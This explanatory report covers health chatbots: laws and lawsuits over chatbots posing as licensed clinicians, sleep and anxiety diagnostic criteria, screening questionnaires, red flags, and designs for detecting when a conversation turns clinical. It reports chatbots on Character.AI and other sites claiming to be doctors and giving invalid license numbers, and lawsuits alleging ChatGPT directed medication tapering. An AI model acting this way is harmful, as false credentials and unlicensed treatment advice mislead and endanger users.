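The 59% figure probably overstates how common titles are among health GPTs, since many of the search terms were themselves titles. A title also doesn't always mean a chatbot is posing as a professional. One of the ten most-used GPTs was called "Mental Health Therapist", but it drafted session notes for professionals. Chu and colleagues coded names and descriptions, so their count doesn't measure how often these chatbots diagnosed or treated anyone.

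The GPTs had taken part in more than 360,000 conversations, and one of them, "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", accounted for about 55%. A regulator could therefore have reached most of the audience by dealing with a handful of products. That GPT's name would be a problem under Nevada's later law, despite the words in parentheses.

A chatbot can also claim credentials that its public description never mentions. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when prompted. On some sites, the reporter had to write the description that made the character a doctor. Results from those sites are weaker evidence that the companies were offering characters as doctors, but the companies' software still produced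 the false license numbers.

### Unlicensed practice in court

Pennsylvania had already sued over the same behavior on Character.AI, a site where users talk to characters that other users have created. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, accuses Character Technologies, which owns the site, of practicing medicine without a license. A state investigator chose "Emilie", a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, and wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, Emilie said this was "within my remit as a Doctor", and later gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number. The character had drawn about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April.

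Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act covers both practicing medicine and attempting to offer medical services. The state can obtain an injunction without showing that anyone was injured, so its case against Character.AI is simpler than a suit for damages. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration also sought a preliminary injunction. Other states have taken different routes. Texas opened an investigation into characters that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Kentucky sued under its consumer protection law over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

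By mid-October Character Technologies was in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says 40 attorneys general asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale of the business. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but an exception lets governments enforce their regulatory laws, so Pennsylvania's petition can probably continue.

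The private lawsuits against OpenAI are mainly about what ChatGPT advised, rather than what it called itself. In the Florida case over a pulmonary embolism, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed Scott Winters with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026) covers a suit by David Rosenthal, who says the chatbot helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

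If the allegations are accurate, all three involve individualized advice, and the tapering schedule is an especially dangerous kind of treatment direction. It is less clear whether software can "practice medicine", because the licensing laws were written for people. Plaintiffs may be able to win without settling that question. Bloomberg Law reports that the family in the earlier overdose case also claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence. These cases are all recent, and their claims are still allegations.

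A chatbot company might argue that its advice is speech and that the First Amendment limits a state's power to license it. A federal appeals court recently made that argument somewhat harder to make. It upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a state license to consult patients by telemedicine, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. The court held that the rule fits a long tradition of regulating medical practice and does not trigger strict First Amendment scrutiny. But that case involved doctors treating patients, and a court could still decide that a chatbot that discusses sleep with anyone is more like a book than a doctor.

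### Whether the laws protect people or cut off help

The case for protecting titles is strong. A license shows a patient that someone has checked the therapist's training and can discipline them for misconduct, and a chatbot that calls itself a therapist benefits from that trust without either safeguard. California's law takes very little away from users, since a chatbot can give the same breathing exercise without claiming a license. A California State Assembly committee analysis listed Kaiser Permanente and several associations of health workers as supporters and recorded no opposition.

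Justifying a ban on the service itself requires a further argument, that AI therapy can harm people even when they know it is AI. Palmer and Schwan (2025) make this argument in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*. Some platforms let users set how much empathy a chatbot shows and how willing it is to challenge them. Therapy often depends on testing a patient's view of events against reality, so users who make the chatbot agreeable may remove the part of therapy they need. In the stress conversation, such a chatbot might agree that the user is about to be fired.

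Licensed professionals also have an interest in these laws. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, a statement by the state's social workers' association, defends the Nevada law as protecting both public safety and the integrity of licensed professionals. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a description of the Illinois act as also "protecting the jobs" of behavioral health providers. The safety argument can still be right, but this interest is a reason to want evidence from people who don't compete with the software.

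Critics worry about people who have no therapist. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, a think tank commentary, argues that the state could be denying residents a safe and effective treatment. Calling it "safe and effective" is a large assumption, since FDA has authorized no generative AI device for mental health. But the access problem is real. Palmer and Schwan cite estimates that US providers meet only 26.4% of the need for mental health care and that about 52% of counties have no provider. They also argue that regulation won't stop determined people from using chatbots as therapists.

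If they are right, the service bans may mostly change which chatbot people use. Nevada's "specifically programmed" test, in particular, could drive out an app that psychologists designed to treat anxiety, while users could still discuss the same anxiety with a general chatbot not designed to treat it. Utah gives companies the opposite incentive, because involving therapists and testing for harm helps them qualify for its legal defense. Its approach seems better for people who would otherwise get no help, if someone checks that companies follow the policies they file.

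A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would partly address the lack of evidence by adding a limited research exemption to the 2025 act. Investigators could study AI therapy under safeguards, but selling it to the public would remain banned.

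## When a sleep or stress problem becomes clinical

To judge whether someone with a sleep or stress problem is ill, clinicians ask how often the problem occurs, how long it has lasted, how much it distresses the person, how much it interferes with daily life and whether something else explains it better. Device law and licensing law give little guidance on which users are ill.

### Insomnia, anxiety and a bad week

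Many clinicians use the criteria for insomnia disorder in the *International Classification of Sleep Disorders*. Sweetman, Putland and colleagues (2026) set them out in *Management of adult insomnia in Australia*, a joint statement by six sleep and primary care organizations. A person has the disorder if all of these are true:

- They have trouble falling asleep, have trouble staying asleep or wake earlier than they want.
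- They have at least one related daytime problem, such as tiredness, poor concentration, irritability or worry about sleep.
- They have enough time and a suitable place to sleep.
- The problems occur at least three times a week.
- The problems are not solely due to another sleep disorder, a medical or mental disorder, or a medicine or other substance.

Insomnia disorder is acute for the first three months and chronic after that. Clinicians diagnose it from the person's own account and don't need a sleep study, so a long enough conversation with a chatbot could contain most of what a clinician would use. The diagnosis requires that the person have enough time and a suitable place to sleep, which excludes a parent who is up all night with a baby but would sleep well given the chance.

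The manuals differ over which other causes to exclude. *Investigation of the "Not Better Explained" Diagnosis Criteria in Sleep Disorder Classifications*, a review of these rules, reports that the American Psychiatric Association's current manual, DSM-5-TR, lists a wide range of alternatives, including medical and mental disorders, while the sleep classification lists only other sleep disorders and outside circumstances. The Australian version of that classification does list medical and mental disorders, which conflicts with the review. The difference probably matters little in practice, because the Australian version excludes only insomnia that is *solely* due to something else. Sweetman and colleagues want clinicians to treat insomnia alongside depression or pain rather than dismiss it as a symptom.

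The criteria for acute insomnia set a maximum duration but no minimum, so three bad nights in one week, followed by irritable days, could meet them if read literally. Sweetman and colleagues report that 30–50% of adults have acute insomnia symptoms at any given time. The problem goes away in 70–80% of cases, and 2–20% of people with acute insomnia go on to develop chronic insomnia.

Chronic insomnia is much more persistent than short-term insomnia. In a five-year study of 3,073 adults that the statement cites, 37.5% of those who had insomnia at the start still reported it at every annual follow-up. Advice about sleep habits is not an adequate treatment for chronic insomnia on its own, and the recommended first treatment is cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia. A chatbot that offers only a bedtime routine may therefore be giving good advice to someone who has slept badly for a week, but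 the same advice may be inadequate after a year.

Anxiety is normal. The American Psychiatric Association describes it as a response to stress that can be useful, for example by sharpening attention before a test, as *Effects of sex and gender on the etiologies and presentation* notes. Generalized anxiety disorder lasts longer. The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* give the criteria from DSM-5, the manual's previous edition. The person worries excessively about several things, on most days for at least six months, and finds the worry hard to control. They also have at least three of six symptoms: restlessness, tiredness, poor concentration, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep. These problems must cause significant distress or interfere with the person's life. Clinicians also look for other causes, such as an overactive thyroid or too much caffeine.

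Someone who lies awake for a week before a presentation is worried about one event, and the worry will probably end when the event does. Four of the six listed symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder (tiredness, poor concentration, irritability and disturbed sleep) are also symptoms of insomnia, so the list is less useful for telling the two apart. The most informative question to ask a tired, irritable user is whether they can stop worrying.

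### What the questionnaires measure

When a chatbot asks how often someone sleeps badly and how much it bothers them, the conversation starts to resemble a screening questionnaire. Screening identifies people who should have a proper assessment, while diagnosis establishes whether a person has a disorder, usually through a clinical interview or, for sleep apnea, an overnight test. Four questionnaires are especially relevant to sleep and stress.

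The seven questions in the Insomnia Severity Index cover falling asleep, staying asleep, waking early, satisfaction with sleep, interference with daily life, how noticeable the effects are to others and how much the problem worries the person. According to ePROVIDE, an online catalog of such instruments, the index is not intended as a diagnostic tool. In *The insomnia severity index*, Morin, Belleville and colleagues (2011) tested how well the index detects insomnia in a community sample.

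STOP-Bang screens for sleep apnea with eight yes-or-no items: snoring, tiredness, observed pauses in breathing, high blood pressure, high body mass index, older age, a thick neck and male sex. Three positive answers indicate some risk, and five indicate high risk. Chen, Pivetta and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of its accuracy in *Validation of the STOP-Bang questionnaire for screening of obstructive sleep apnea*.

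The GAD-7 measures how often a person has had each of seven signs of anxiety in the past two weeks, such as being unable to stop worrying. None of its questions is about sleep. *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales* (Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on its accuracy from 48 studies. The PHQ-9 covers the nine symptoms of major depression over the same period, including disturbed sleep and thoughts of death or self-harm. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) combines data from 44,503 people.

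| Questionnaire | Condition | Score range | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia Severity Index | Insomnia | 0–28 | 10 | 86% | 88% |
| STOP-Bang | Moderate to severe sleep apnea | 0–8 | 3 | 88% | 42% |
| GAD-7 | Generalized anxiety disorder | 0–21 | 10 | 64% | 91% |
| PHQ-9 | Major depression | 0–27 | 10 | 85% | 85% |

STOP-Bang catches most cases but also raises many false alarms. In the general population studies, about 21% of people had moderate to severe apnea, meaning at least 15 interruptions in breathing per hour of sleep. In 1,000 such people, the questionnaire would catch about 187 of the 213 with apnea but also flag about 456 of the 787 without it. Chen, Pivetta and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider a missed case far worse than an unnecessary test.

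The GAD-7 has the opposite weakness. If 120 of 1,000 people have generalized anxiety disorder, it flags 156 people, but only 77 of them have the disorder, and it misses the other 43 who do. It may do even worse outside clinics, where Aktürk and colleagues estimate that it detects only half of all cases. That estimate comes from five studies and is very uncertain, but chatbot users are probably more like the people in those studies than like hospital patients. Across all settings, sensitivity ranged from 9% to 91% in individual studies.

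A high PHQ-9 score is also not enough for a diagnosis. If 1,000 people are screened and 100 of them have major depression, the published accuracy implies that 85 of those 100 will score high, along with 135 people who don't have it. Negeri and colleagues note that even when a person is clearly depressed, only a further interview can show whether the episode is part of major depression or bipolar disorder. The distinction matters because an antidepressant taken on its own can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder.

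All these figures come from people who answered fixed questions. A chatbot that asks similar questions in its own words, or guesses the answers from what a user has mentioned, can't be assumed to be as accurate.

### Red flags that a mild score can hide

Suppose a woman of 35 is always tired, and her partner hears her breathing stop at night. If she doesn't snore and has a normal weight, neck size and blood pressure, she scores two on STOP-Bang, which is below the cut-off. She still needs an assessment. A red flag is a symptom or circumstance of this kind, which calls for professional assessment even when the rest of the picture is mild. For sleep and stress, the main ones are these:

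- Witnessed pauses in breathing matter because untreated sleep apnea can lead to high blood pressure and heart disease, and many people who have it don't feel sleepy, so a partner's remark may be the only clue.
- Dangerous daytime sleepiness means falling asleep without intending to, above all at the wheel. People with insomnia often feel exhausted but can't nap, so unintended sleep suggests another cause, such as apnea or a sedating medicine. It can also kill someone before anyone finds the cause.
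- Little need for sleep, combined with high energy, may be mania. People with insomnia want more sleep, whereas someone in a manic episode may feel rested after three hours. They may also spend recklessly or take dangerous risks without thinking that anything is wrong, and so score low on a questionnaire that asks how much their sleep bothers them.
- Suicidal thoughts can lead to death whatever else the person reports. One PHQ-9 question covers them, and it adds at most 3 points to a score of up to 27, so a person who has such thoughts nearly every day can still be well below the cut-off.
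- Chest pain that the user calls stress may be a heart attack or a blood clot in the lungs. A panic attack can feel similar, and a text description can't reliably tell them apart. A high GAD-7 score is no reassurance, because anxious people have heart attacks too.
- Sedative withdrawal can cause seizures when someone suddenly stops benzodiazepines (a common class of sedatives) or heavy drinking. Its milder signs are sleeplessness and anxiety, so the person may think the original problem has returned and ask for sleep tips.
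- Pregnancy makes poor sleep easy to dismiss as normal. But the poor sleep may be a sign of depression, new snoring can accompany dangerously high blood pressure, and some sleep medicines are unsuitable.
- Childhood changes what the symptoms mean. A child with apnea may be restless and inattentive instead of sleepy. Adult cut-offs don't apply, and Chen, Pivetta and colleagues excluded studies of children, as well as of pregnant women, from their review.

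Pregnancy and childhood lower the threshold for seeing a professional about a persistent problem, and they make general advice less reliable. Unlike the rest, they are not symptoms, so a pregnant woman who has slept badly for two nights doesn't need urgent care for that alone.

### Why less time in bed can be harmful

Bedtime restriction, one of the most effective treatments for insomnia, sounds like a wellness tip. It limits the time a person spends in bed to roughly the time they sleep. Someone who sleeps six of their eight hours in bed might go to bed two hours later and get up at the same time. They become sleepier, fall asleep faster and wake less often. Once they are asleep for most of their time in bed, they extend that time a little each week.

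The treatment depends on making people sleepier at first, and some people can't safely lose sleep. Sweetman and colleagues warn that the standard method may be unsuitable for people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or epilepsy. Short nights can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder and seizures in people with epilepsy, and can worsen psychotic symptoms. They also advise considering the risks for commercial drivers, pilots, emergency care staff and shift workers, since a tired driver endangers other people too. For patients with conditions such as unmanaged epilepsy or excessive daytime sleepiness, they suggest treatment from a trained clinician instead of a self-guided program.

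Two self-guided programs in the statement, Sleep Ninja and the Headspace sleep app, leave out bedtime restriction. The statement doesn't give their makers' reasons, but there is good reason for caution when an app can't examine its users. A chatbot that suggests going to bed later can't examine them either, and it may have no information about whether the user has epilepsy or drives a truck.

### An eight-turn conversation

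A user who has been sleeping badly might ask a chatbot for a bedtime routine. The request shows that the user is unhappy with their sleep, but not how long the problem has lasted, how often it happens or why. The most useful question is how the user feels during the day, because the answer could reveal impairment, low mood or dangerous sleepiness.

The user replies that they have been lying awake for over an hour, four or five nights a week, since starting a new job two months ago. That is frequent enough for insomnia disorder, which would be acute at two months, and the job is a plausible trigger. The user hasn't said how they function during the day, so the chatbot should ask again.

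In the third message, the user says they are irritable and have made several mistakes at work. The diagnosis requires daytime problems like these. It is still unclear whether the user allows enough time for sleep or whether something else explains the trouble. Asking when they go to bed and get up would settle the first point.

A user tells a chatbot that they go to bed at eleven in a quiet room and get up at seven, which allows enough time for sleep. They add that two weekends ago they stayed up until four on both nights and felt fantastic. This sounds like a warning sign of mania, but the chatbot doesn't know whether the user had a reason to stay up or needed to make up the sleep. It should ask if they were tired afterwards.

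In the fifth message, the user explains that it was their sister's wedding, and that they slept until noon both days and were exhausted on Monday. The cue was harmless, since someone in a manic episode typically wouldn't have needed the extra sleep. The user could still have had a manic episode in the past, but the wedding isn't evidence of one. The largest remaining gap is which medicines, alcohol or other drugs they use, so that is the best thing to ask about.

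The user then writes that they have taken temazepam, a benzodiazepine, nearly every night for six weeks. The tablets came from a relative and ran out two days ago. Suddenly stopping a sedative after weeks of use calls for professional assessment even if nothing else is wrong. It is still unclear what dose the user took and whether withdrawal has begun. The most urgent question is whether they have had any shaking, confusion or seizures since stopping.

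The user has had no confusion or seizures, but their hands are a little shaky. They hope this will pass by Monday because their new job is driving a delivery van. Withdrawal has probably begun, and they may have made some of their mistakes at work while driving. It is unclear whether they are safe to drive, and the most useful question for the chatbot to ask is whether they have nodded off or drifted while driving.

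In the eighth message, the user says they drifted out of their lane while driving the day before, which is a second red flag. Lost sleep, withdrawal or undiagnosed apnea could be the cause, and a clinician would have to find out which. The most useful thing the chatbot can still ask is whether the user has to drive again before a clinician can see them.

A cautious clinician might consider the problem clinical by the third message, when the user has described two months of frequent insomnia that affects their work. Another might suggest better habits and wait a few weeks. By the sixth message, clinicians would have little reason to disagree that it is clinical. If the chatbot had recommended bedtime restriction after the third message, it would have reduced the sleep of a professional driver who had just stopped a sedative. A questionnaire might not have prevented this, because none of the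 four includes a question about sleeping tablets.

### Whether there is a sharp line

Sleeplessness and worry vary continuously in severity, and Sweetman and colleagues call the three-month threshold for chronic insomnia arbitrary in practice. They compare two people who have each had insomnia for two months. Habits such as spending too long in bed sustain one person's insomnia, so behavioral therapy is appropriate. A bereavement is the direct cause of the other's, and a clinician might consider short-term medication. Duration doesn't distinguish these two cases. It can also mislead when insomnia comes and goes, because someone with repeated bouts may need treatment without ever having had insomnia for three unbroken months.

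The six-month rule for generalized anxiety disorder is also a convention. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, no longer strictly requires six months, according to *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders*. A person who has worried uncontrollably for five months could therefore have the disorder under one manual but not the other.

Questionnaire cut-offs vary even more. Morin and colleagues found that a score of 10 on the Insomnia Severity Index worked best in their community sample, but *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* gives 15 as a common threshold for clinically meaningful insomnia. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a study of 400 psychiatric outpatients in which the best cut-off was 14 under one manual's definition of insomnia and 11 under another's. In a small group of pregnant women, *DSM-5 insomnia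 disorder in pregnancy* found that a cut-off of 15 identified only 37% of cases, while a cut-off of 10 identified 84%. A score of 12 would therefore meet some of these cut-offs but not others.

Choosing a cut-off for a screening questionnaire means trading missed cases against false alarms. *Obstructive sleep apnea screening performance of the STOP-BANG questionnaire* reports that, in patients with an irregular heartbeat, raising the cut-off from three to five increased the specificity for moderate or severe apnea from 26% to 78% but reduced the sensitivity from 91% to 46%. The disease itself doesn't determine which cut-off is correct. A clinic with a long waiting list might reasonably choose a different one from a clinic that treats truck drivers.

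The distinction between ordinary trouble and disorder is meaningful even though the boundary is inexact. Someone who sleeps badly before an exam is clearly different from someone who has lost a job after two years of insomnia. Fixed cut-offs also let researchers compare studies and let clinics treat similar patients alike. They are weakest in the middle of the range, where a few more facts about the person help more than a precise score. Red flags are less vague because one fact can be enough, though they have borderline cases too, such as a single pause in breathing that a partner half remembers.

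Even if everyone agreed on a line, an assistant could not apply it to facts the user hasn't disclosed. When the delivery driver asked for a bedtime routine, they had already run out of temazepam after six weeks of use. They needed professional help from the first message, but that message didn't mention the tablets. The conversation became clinical only later because that shift depends on what the user has disclosed, not on how ill they are. Sweetman and colleagues estimate that 10–15% of adults have chronic insomnia at any given time, and the share is presumably higher among people who ask for help with their sleep. Some requests for a bedtime routine will therefore come from people who already have a disorder and haven't mentioned it.

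## How a system can notice the change during a conversation

The delivery driver who ran out of temazepam is a hard case for software. The first five messages gave no reason for urgent care. In the sixth, the driver wrote about a relative's sleeping tablets that had run out two days earlier, but didn't mention suicide or violence, the dangers developers most often build detectors for. To notice the change, a system has to connect facts from different messages, work out what information is still missing and decide when the facts justify seeing a clinician.

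### Checking each message

The simplest design is a classifier that sorts each new message on its own. It works when one message contains all the evidence, such as "I fell asleep at the wheel yesterday," but fails on "I stopped them on Saturday" because "them" refers to sleeping tablets mentioned in an earlier message. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scores each exchange separately and acknowledges that its scores can't reflect how earlier context changes a message's meaning.

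A classifier also detects only the categories its developer chose. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot by the company Spring Health with 125 adults who had at least mild anxiety or depression. A classifier monitored the transcripts in real time for signs of harm to the user, harm to others or harm from others. The team set it to high sensitivity because the chatbot was at an early stage, and a clinician reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours.

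Ten participants triggered an alert, and none of them needed a phone call. The five alerts about self-harm came from remarks about experiences such as fearing death during a panic attack or feeling like a burden, and none involved suicidal thoughts. The pilot is weak evidence about missed cases, because the team had excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. The delivery driver's message about the tablets would not have matched any of the three categories.

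Small error rates also add up over a conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent. The chance of no false alarm in 20 turns is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%, so about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would trigger at least one. Participants in the pilot had a median of 157 exchanges each, and at the same error rate, about 79% of people with that many would have triggered a false alarm. The observed 8% implies an error rate of roughly one in 2,000 messages, so even a classifier set to high sensitivity must leave nearly all messages unflagged.

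### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common clinical conversations are. In another illustration, 2% of 10,000 conversations are clinical, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It catches 180 of the 200 clinical conversations, but it also wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800. Only 180 of its 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct.

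The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

| Clinical share of 10,000 conversations | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.07% | about 6 | about 500 | 1% |

The lowest rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure counts users, not conversations, but it gives a sense of scale. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A sleep app has an easier task because people come to it with a sleep problem. A detector that works well in that app could produce almost only false alarms across all of ChatGPT.

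### Reading the whole conversation

A detector can reduce false alarms by using more context and checking its own alarms. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the company Sword Health. A small classifier processes each new message together with all the earlier ones. If it flags a message, a slower reasoning model checks whether the risk is real or the user was exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or describing the past. If the reasoning model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions from a clinical protocol before the chatbot replies.

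The second check can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose it keeps 95% of the 180 true alarms in the 2% example and discards 80% of the 490 false ones. That leaves 171 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about 64% of alarms are correct instead of 27%, but the system misses nine more cases.

Areias and colleagues tested their system on simulated conversations that licensed psychologists had labeled. It flagged 92% of the risky conversations and left 85% of the safe ones alone. When judged on single messages, it flagged 57% of the risky ones and left 96% of the safe ones alone. Much of the difference comes from timing, since the system first flagged risk at the same turn as the psychologists in 55% of risky conversations and at a later turn in 35%. When more than one psychologist saw risk in a conversation, they chose the same turn only 61% of the time. The researchers counted a turn as risky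 if any one psychologist flagged it, which makes the system look slower because it is compared with the earliest opinion.

These results also suggest that false alarms cluster in certain conversations, probably ones that did contain some risk. The conversations averaged about 14 turns, so if the errors on 4% of safe messages were independent, about 44% of safe conversations would have triggered an alarm. Only 15% did. The 18% in the earlier illustration may therefore be too high for a real detector with a 1% error rate.

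The system covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it would also have missed the temazepam. A developer could add sedative withdrawal as a category, but the model would still have to connect a mention of tablets in one message with shaky hands in the next. Performance held up in conversations of 11 to 18 turns, but only 47 of the tested conversations were longer than 18 turns.

### Keeping a record of what is known and missing

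Some systems extract facts from the conversation and store them in a structured record. In an example from *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark for medical triage, the patient first reports nausea and abdominal discomfort. The second turn adds a heart rate of 102 and pain of 6 out of 10, the third adds high blood pressure and diabetes, and the fourth adds three medicines. The record after each turn is the previous record plus any facts first stated in that turn (Z<sub>t</sub> = Z<sub>t−1</sub> ∪ ΔZ<sub>t</sub>). The benchmark also tracks whether the patient or the clinician revealed each fact.

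If a system only added facts to its record, the delivery driver's record would contain both "takes temazepam nightly" and "ran out two days ago" without showing that one had replaced the other, and the danger comes from that change. *MedGraph* (2026), a memory system for long-term medical dialogue, replaces an outdated state and keeps a short description of the old one. It always retains safety-critical facts. It also records whose health each fact concerns, which matters for sleep because "my partner hears me stop breathing" and "my partner stops breathing" are about different patients.

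A record of the conversation can list the questions nobody has asked yet. *Proactive Knowledge Inquiry in Doctor-Patient Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that tracks missing information and unfinished risk checks, and measures how many turns it takes to complete them all. The evaluation used only ten scripted dialogues, so it is weak evidence of a benefit to patients. Still, such a record addresses a real problem, because a model working from the transcript alone can easily treat an unasked question as if the user had answered "no." After the delivery driver's third message, a good record would have listed medicines and driving as unknown. The record can only track the fields its designer included, and if the software misreads an answer, the mistake stays in the record.

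### Adding up the clues

A single clue is often weak evidence, but several together can be strong. Combining them usually starts with a prior, the probability that someone needs an assessment before any clues appear. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, how many times more common it is among people who need an assessment than among people who don't. The calculation uses odds, so a probability of 5% becomes odds of 5 to 95.

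Suppose a user with a prior of 5% mentions two independent clues with likelihood ratios of 3 and 4. The numbers are again illustrative:

- After the first clue, the odds are 5 × 3 to 95, or 15 to 95, a probability of about 14%.
- After the second, they are 15 × 4 to 95, or 60 to 95, a probability of about 39%.

Neither clue would have been enough to raise the probability above 20% on its own.

Real clues are rarely independent. Tiredness and poor concentration tend to occur together because lost sleep causes both, so once a user has mentioned tiredness, poor concentration adds less evidence. If its likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, the final probability is about 19% instead of 39%. A structured record also helps the system avoid counting tiredness as three clues when a user mentions it in three messages.

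Multiplying the ratios can also understate the danger. Sleeping three hours and feeling energetic are each weak signs of mania, but feeling energetic after several nights of three hours' sleep is a much stronger sign than their separate ratios imply.

### Choosing when to escalate

A probability of 39% doesn't determine what the chatbot should do, because that also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the user needs an assessment, *M* the cost of missing someone who does and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Staying silent then has an expected cost of *pM*, and escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Escalating is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which simplifies to:

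*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is therefore the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The user at 39% is well above it, and so is a user flagged by the detector whose alarms are right 27% of the time. It can therefore make sense to act on alarms even when most of them are false. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and neither user would reach it.

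One threshold isn't enough, because suggesting an appointment is far less burdensome than sending an ambulance. A user can be above the threshold for an appointment but below the one for an ambulance. Weighing these burdens also requires value judgments, which a developer has to make for people in very different situations. The formula also depends on an accurate probability, and a model's estimate of 39% may be too high or too low.

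A chatbot can also ask a question before deciding. *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes a triage system that does this, treating the patient's condition as only partly observable. On each turn, the system can advance the consultation, ask a clarifying question or hand the patient to a physician. A question is most valuable when the answer could put the user on either side of the threshold.

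### Asking before answering

Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026), in *HerHealthGPT*, describe a chatbot for women's reproductive health that can hold back an answer until it has asked enough. On every turn, the model chooses one of four response modes:

- *Ask* poses a follow-up question.
- *Conclude* gives guidance with sources.
- *Inform* answers a general question.
- *Decline* turns down a request outside the chatbot's scope.

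Each conclusion carries one of four action codes, for emergency care, urgent care the same day, a routine appointment or self-care.

The software then flags a conclusion as premature if one more answer could trigger a more serious warning-sign rule. It also flags a conclusion if the user has answered fewer than three questions, a useful question remains and no warning sign has appeared. It then prompts the model once for a revised decision that identifies the missing information. It doesn't repeat this check on the revision, so the model can still give a premature answer.

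A sleep version of this check could have helped the delivery driver. If, after the third message, the chatbot had been about to recommend less time in bed, the software could have found that one answer about medicines might trigger a rule on sedative withdrawal. The chatbot would then have asked about medicines before making the recommendation.

HerHealthGPT has 17 warning-sign rules, but they only guide the model. The software doesn't force an escalation when a rule applies, which is a serious weakness. In a separate test of the system's components, the version best at identifying the user's concern recognized only one of 18 urgent messages as urgent. The 18 messages came from three cases, and the test did not use the full live system, so the true rate is very uncertain. A rule about seizures after stopping a sedative is simple enough for ordinary code to enforce once the facts are in the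 record.

Albattra and colleagues also tested a component that decides when to ask for clarification. It flagged 77 of the 90 messages that needed a question (85.6%) and did not flag 86.2% of the 450 that didn't. About 55% of the messages it flagged therefore needed a question. That rate may be acceptable for a question, which takes the user a few seconds to answer, but would be less acceptable for a referral. The versions that the team had trained further on health data never asked for clarification when it was needed, perhaps because their training examples rewarded answering.

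General chatbots also tend to answer before asking questions. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, physicians often began with a series of questions, while chatbots listed possible explanations and added an occasional question. User satisfaction can hide this problem. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on simulated users and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs that health users expressed, but only 41 for covering the questions their cases called for. For example, a user who asks for a quick bedtime routine may be happy with the answer even if the chatbot never asked about medicines.

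### Reasoning over written rules

A developer can also write down what the chatbot must and must not do, and have the model reason over those rules before it answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, call this test-time deliberation. In their method, Align3, the model first works out the most helpful answer that follows the rules on content and style. Near the end of its reasoning, it receives the safety rules and removes anything that breaks them. It then checks the planned answer against all the rules and fills any gaps.

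Zhang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including personal health education. A reply scored zero if it broke any safety rule. A safe reply scored at least 30%, and more if it also followed the rules on helpfulness. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model scored 51.03% without reasoning, 57.32% with ordinary reasoning and 62.92% with Align3. About half of the improvement came from ordinary reasoning. These scores are averages across all five tasks, which included children's stories and travel plans, so the gain for health alone may differ.

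The study also found a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. One very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, followed the safety rules in 79% of replies but met only 27% of the helpfulness rules. A sleep chatbot that answered every question with "see a doctor" could similarly follow most safety rules while giving little help.

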